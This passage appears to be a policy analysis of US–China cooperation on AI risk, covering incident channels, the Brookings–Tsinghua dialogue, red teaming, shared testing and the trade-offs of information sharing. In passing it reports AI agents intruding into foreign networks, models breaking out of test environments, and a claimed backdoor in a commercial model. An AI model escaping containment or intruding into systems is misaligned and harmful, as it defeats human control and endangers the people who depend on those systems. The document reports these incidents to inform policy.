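Asia Society also expects the two governments to start with risks they both recognise, including at least cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. It expects them to reach loss of control over AI only if things go very well. "Cybersecurity" is too broad a starting point because it includes the subject on which they most suspect each other. Accidental intrusions would be a narrower one, and Chinese regulators have already described them in writing.

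As in the hospital case, though, the affected government may have to decide whether to talk before it knows that an intrusion was accidental. This is a reason to set a low threshold for warnings. Zhang Hongjiang expects a channel to reduce misjudgement but says people are still working out how serious an incident must be before one country tells another.

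## Talks, exercises and shared testing as ways to reach a common view of AI risk

Writing about the 2023 workshop, Shoker and colleagues suggested that red teaming, table-top games and incident sharing could give governments that judge AI risk differently the data they need to assess the danger. Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave. In a table-top game, officials or experts talk through an imaginary emergency.

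Shared data can bring two governments' estimates closer together even when one of them partly distrusts it. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that two governments disagree about how often an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network spreads further before anyone stops it. One says 1% and the other 20%, and each holds its view about as firmly as if it had watched 100 intrusions. They then run 1,000 trials together, and the agent spreads in 50 of them. The first government's estimate rises to 51/1,100, or 4.6%, and the second's falls to 70/1,100, or 6.4%. If the first government suspects rigging and gives the trials only a tenth of their weight, its estimate still rises to 6/200, or 3%.

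Under the earlier rule, a government that did not fear emboldening its rival answered a call whenever it put the chance of escalation above 2%. The suspicious government would now answer if it used the chance of spreading as a rough estimate of the chance of escalation.

Trials like these show only how a model behaves. Table-top games are a better way to find out how the other side's generals would react to an intrusion, which matters at least as much.

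### What each measure gives away

Incident sharing is routine in aviation and health care, where operators can learn from one another's accidents. The workshop's military example was the destroyer USS John S. McCain, where new touchscreen controls and the crew's confusion about the settings contributed to a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors. Participants wanted a database of security incidents caused by foundation models, because existing public databases mainly collected journalists' reports. They did not settle which behaviour would count as an incident, or how to check a report without exposing trade secrets and users' data. Removing names and using a trusted third party would help with the second problem.

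A report about a rival's product can easily look like an accusation. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) recounts that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then barred its staff from using the model. Xiao, a deputy director at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, treats this as a sign of growing mistrust, although sharing information about vulnerabilities is supposed to reduce mistrust.

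System cards, in which developers describe a model's uses, limits and test results, can be shared without giving others access to the model, which limits how much they reveal. But outsiders can't easily check them, and a rival may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its models can do. Shoker and colleagues therefore wanted to back up the cards with joint red teaming. Red teaming requires little knowledge of machine learning, so officials can watch a model do something dangerous for themselves, which is probably more persuasive than reading about it.

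Rivals could begin by jointly testing open-weight models, since anyone can already download them. Evaluators now test these models separately. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites a test in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. If Chinese and American testers had run the test together, Beijing would have less reason to doubt the result.

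| Measure | What a government could learn | What it would reveal | What it could keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident sharing | How often systems fail, and how badly | That safeguards failed | Names, code and users' data |
| System cards | What a developer knows about its model's limits | Test results | The model itself |
| Joint red teaming | What a model does under pressure | That model's weaknesses and some testing methods | Its other models |
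| Table-top exercises | Whom the other side would call, and what it would take for an attack | Some procedures and red lines | Real capabilities, since the crisis is imaginary |
| Shared evaluations | Whether both sides measure danger in the same way | The test questions | The scores |

The workshop also recommended marking AI-generated material, for example with watermarks, so that governments could trace it to its source. This could help an official who receives a suspicious video in a crisis, but forgers can remove watermarks or add them to authentic footage.

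A government can also publish its procedures, or just name the people who must approve a worrying system. Doing so reveals very little and shows a rival that somebody is responsible.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Subjects included loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and confidence-building measures. The two sides also produced three reports on AI terminology, which are useful preparation for a channel whose two founding texts use different words for AI.

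The members meet privately, and some then publish essays to which colleagues from both countries reply. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases:

1. Initiation, when a system fails or a government uses one in a dangerous way.
2. Action, which is what the other side sees the system do.
3. Effect, meaning the harm to people, infrastructure, forces or the environment.
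4. Response, in which the injured state repairs the damage, fights back or retaliates, perhaps with AI systems that can fail in turn.

Sisson then asks how two governments could decide which dangers to tackle first. They could multiply each danger's probability by its seriousness, count the scenarios in which a type of system might cause a crisis, or start with the systems closest to military use. Sisson concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities and no reason to be more confident in one method than in another.

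Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, both see this gap in their replies. Sun writes that nobody can calculate the probabilities without more data on real military failures, and he suggests logs that sort errors by type and effect. Kahl proposes a joint classification of failures and incidents. He would also have the two sides exchange testing principles and documents, but no code, and agree on ways to verify text and voice messages on official channels. After years of meetings, the Chinese and American experts wanted much the same thing, a common record of what goes wrong, but they still didn't have one.

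Kahl also explains why military AI is hard to inspect. A drone that uses AI looks much like one that doesn't, and the same software may run on civilian and military networks. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to look so closely that the inspection could expose real weaknesses.

Other essays use scenarios. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan imagines a group that attacks one country and makes it look like the other country's work. He recommends a hotline to clear up who was responsible, and wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse models, including examples of their prompts. In September 2026 Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University described a scenario in which one country's defensive AI system responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what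 happened.

Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same phrase for different degrees of autonomy. Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals, but that the dialogue's work helps to inform official discussions.

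The members disagree about trust. In the replies to Sisson, Xiao calls rebuilding basic mutual trust "the only viable path forward". R. David Edelman, an American participant, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest and that the two governments don't trust each other on these issues. Seven years of meetings support Edelman's view, at least for unofficial talks. But these experts could talk without trust because nothing they said bound either government.

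### Scientists and joint assessments

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior computer scientists from China, the United States and other countries. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI development, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval. Such statements show that prominent Chinese and American scientists share some fears about AI, but the signatories don't control government policy.

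More than 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write the International AI Safety Report. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Xiao proposed these three categories as an agenda for the official dialogue, so the report has at least given one influential Chinese participant terms that Americans also use.

Joint testing is much rarer. Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 to share research and testing methods, but *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that it did not include China. American and Chinese officials are not publicly known to have tested an advanced model together. Xiao adds that researchers from the two countries have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and need places to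 talk where taking part won't make it harder to travel abroad later.

The two governments can still read research from each other's countries. The monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI grew by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a Concordia AI count cited by Jewish World Review. Karson Elmgren, quoted in *MAD problem*, thinks that if the two governments read the same technical papers, both "may take reasonable actions in response" without coordinating. This may be the easiest way to reach a common view, although officials in both countries still need someone to explain the papers.

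### Whether officials changed their minds

At the official talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, according to four attendees interviewed for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). By September 2026, China's own standards committee was warning that models had broken out of test environments.

There is no public evidence that the dialogues caused this change. The committee cited industry reports of models misbehaving. Chinese models had also become far more capable, which made the danger less theoretical for Beijing. An official may have taken the incidents of 2026 more seriously after hearing about loss of control from a Track II participant, but no official has publicly said so.

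The change may also be smaller than it looks. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Washington sent technical experts to Geneva while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. The Chinese committee's first framework, published later in 2024, already mentioned AI that might seek power, so Beijing's technical agencies may have been worried that year even though its diplomats weren't. Some agreement is older still. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned that military AI could cause strategic miscalculation.

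Tech Policy Press gives the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue some credit for laying the groundwork for the Geneva meeting. If that is right, the unofficial talks helped bring officials together but did not get them to agree on what to discuss. Ryan Hass, another American participant and a former White House official, calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation.

Several later agreements resemble Track II proposals. The two governments agreed to set up the incident channel a few weeks after Jiang proposed a hotline, and in November Bessent said that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in military decisions. But many other people had proposed both ideas. Edelman values these talks partly because governments can deny any connection with the results, which also makes the talks' influence very hard to trace.

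General Milley's call in 2020 is still the clearest case of unofficial contacts affecting an official decision. One side learned through those contacts what the other feared, which is easier to achieve than persuading both sides to fear the same thing.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

Sun recommends joint crisis simulations, and Qi Haotian, in a reply to Chan, suggests joint scenario discussions. Participants could learn a lot from these, but one group talking through one crisis can't show whether a communication channel changed the outcome. No published simulation appears to have measured how a channel between Washington and Beijing would affect an AI incident.

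Christian Ruhl's idea of randomly giving some players a working hotline could be adapted for this. Suppose each game has two players, one for each government, and starts with the intrusion into the Guangzhou hospital. If 50% of games without a channel ended in retaliation and 30% of games with one did, researchers would need about 93 games of each kind, or 372 players, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Ruhl's estimates imply a cost of about $250 per player, so the experiment would cost about $93,000.

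A second experiment could test the workshop's claim directly. Every pair would have a channel, but half would first study the same file of earlier AI incidents. If those players used the channel more often, the shared evidence would probably be the reason. Students would be the easiest players to recruit, but they don't have careers to protect, so it would be worth repeating the game with retired officers from both countries.

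### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan doubts that the two governments can agree on binding limits for now, and proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own systems because doing so serves its own security, whatever the other does. The two would then exchange information on new threats and ways to detect and control dangerous abilities, through the official dialogue or, for less sensitive subjects, Track II.

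The United States has more experience of technical safety research, while China has more experience of making companies register and test their models. Sheehan thinks Washington could learn from the Chinese system without copying the censorship that came with it. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that his approach may not be enough.

MacCarthy and Schonander also want an exchange rather than a negotiation, and would discuss red lines only after the two sides had built some confidence. They cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each government affirmed a restraint it wanted for its own reasons. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, wants more ambitious agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a modest degree, American capabilities. An exchange is more likely than such agreements because Beijing already suspects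 that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back.

Working in parallel might help to produce a common assessment of AI risk, though it doesn't require one. An official who knows how the other country tests its AI agents can better judge a warning about one of them.

Safety talks could leak capabilities. Sheehan concedes that working out how to test for an ability can be close to working out how to build it. A detailed test of whether a model can design a pathogen might contain much of what a bad actor needs to know. Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to adopt it.

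That is sensible when the numbers are so lopsided, but they are hypothetical, and nobody can measure either effect so precisely in advance. An official whose orders are to keep America's lead may object to the 2%. There are ways to reduce the leak:

- Discuss general approaches to testing and leave out the technical details, as Sheehan suggests when a direct exchange seems too risky.
- Agree on common measures of dangerous behaviour but keep the results private, an option described in *MAD problem*.
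- Share only information that is already public but hard to find, which the 2023 workshop considered fairly low-risk.

Each of these also makes the exchange less informative. If Washington knows which test Beijing uses but not the score, it can tell that Chinese regulators take a danger seriously, but it can't tell how Chinese models behave. A developer that knows the questions can also train its model to pass. This may not matter much for an incident channel, because the officials at either end need to understand what a warning means but don't need to rank each other's models.

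### Which comes first

In the workshop's formula, a shared view of the risks must come before a successful hotline. Xiao similarly expects official talks to need "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and suggests that governments avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. The US government does not appear to have followed that advice, given the chip controls of 16 November.

Others would start with dialogue. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. All three write for the Institute for Security and Technology, which has done unofficial work in China. *Ahead of Beijing*, by Kelly and Beall, describes testing ideas and building relationships in Shanghai and Beijing as the kind of foundation that serious dialogue needs. McGuire, who would like firmer limits than the current talks offer, said at a Council on Foreign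 Relations panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

The two governments met in Geneva without a common view of AI risk and left without one, which suggests that contact alone shouldn't be expected to achieve too much. But Geneva was a single, badly prepared meeting, and a habit of talking takes more than one meeting to form. Hass says that some rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue seemed to achieve nothing, and then progress came suddenly. If official talks work the same way, a government that gives up after one bad round may miss progress in the next.

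The events of 2026 suggest that incidents may change minds more than talks or studies do. The agreement on a channel came only after AI agents had broken into real systems. Waiting for incidents to change minds is risky, though, because the next one might be serious enough to require a working channel immediately.

The two governments probably already agree enough about accidental intrusions to begin. Although Xiao wants more confidence first, Xiao suggests starting with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could grow into something more formal. Officials could staff the contact points while technical experts were still arguing about what counts as an incident.
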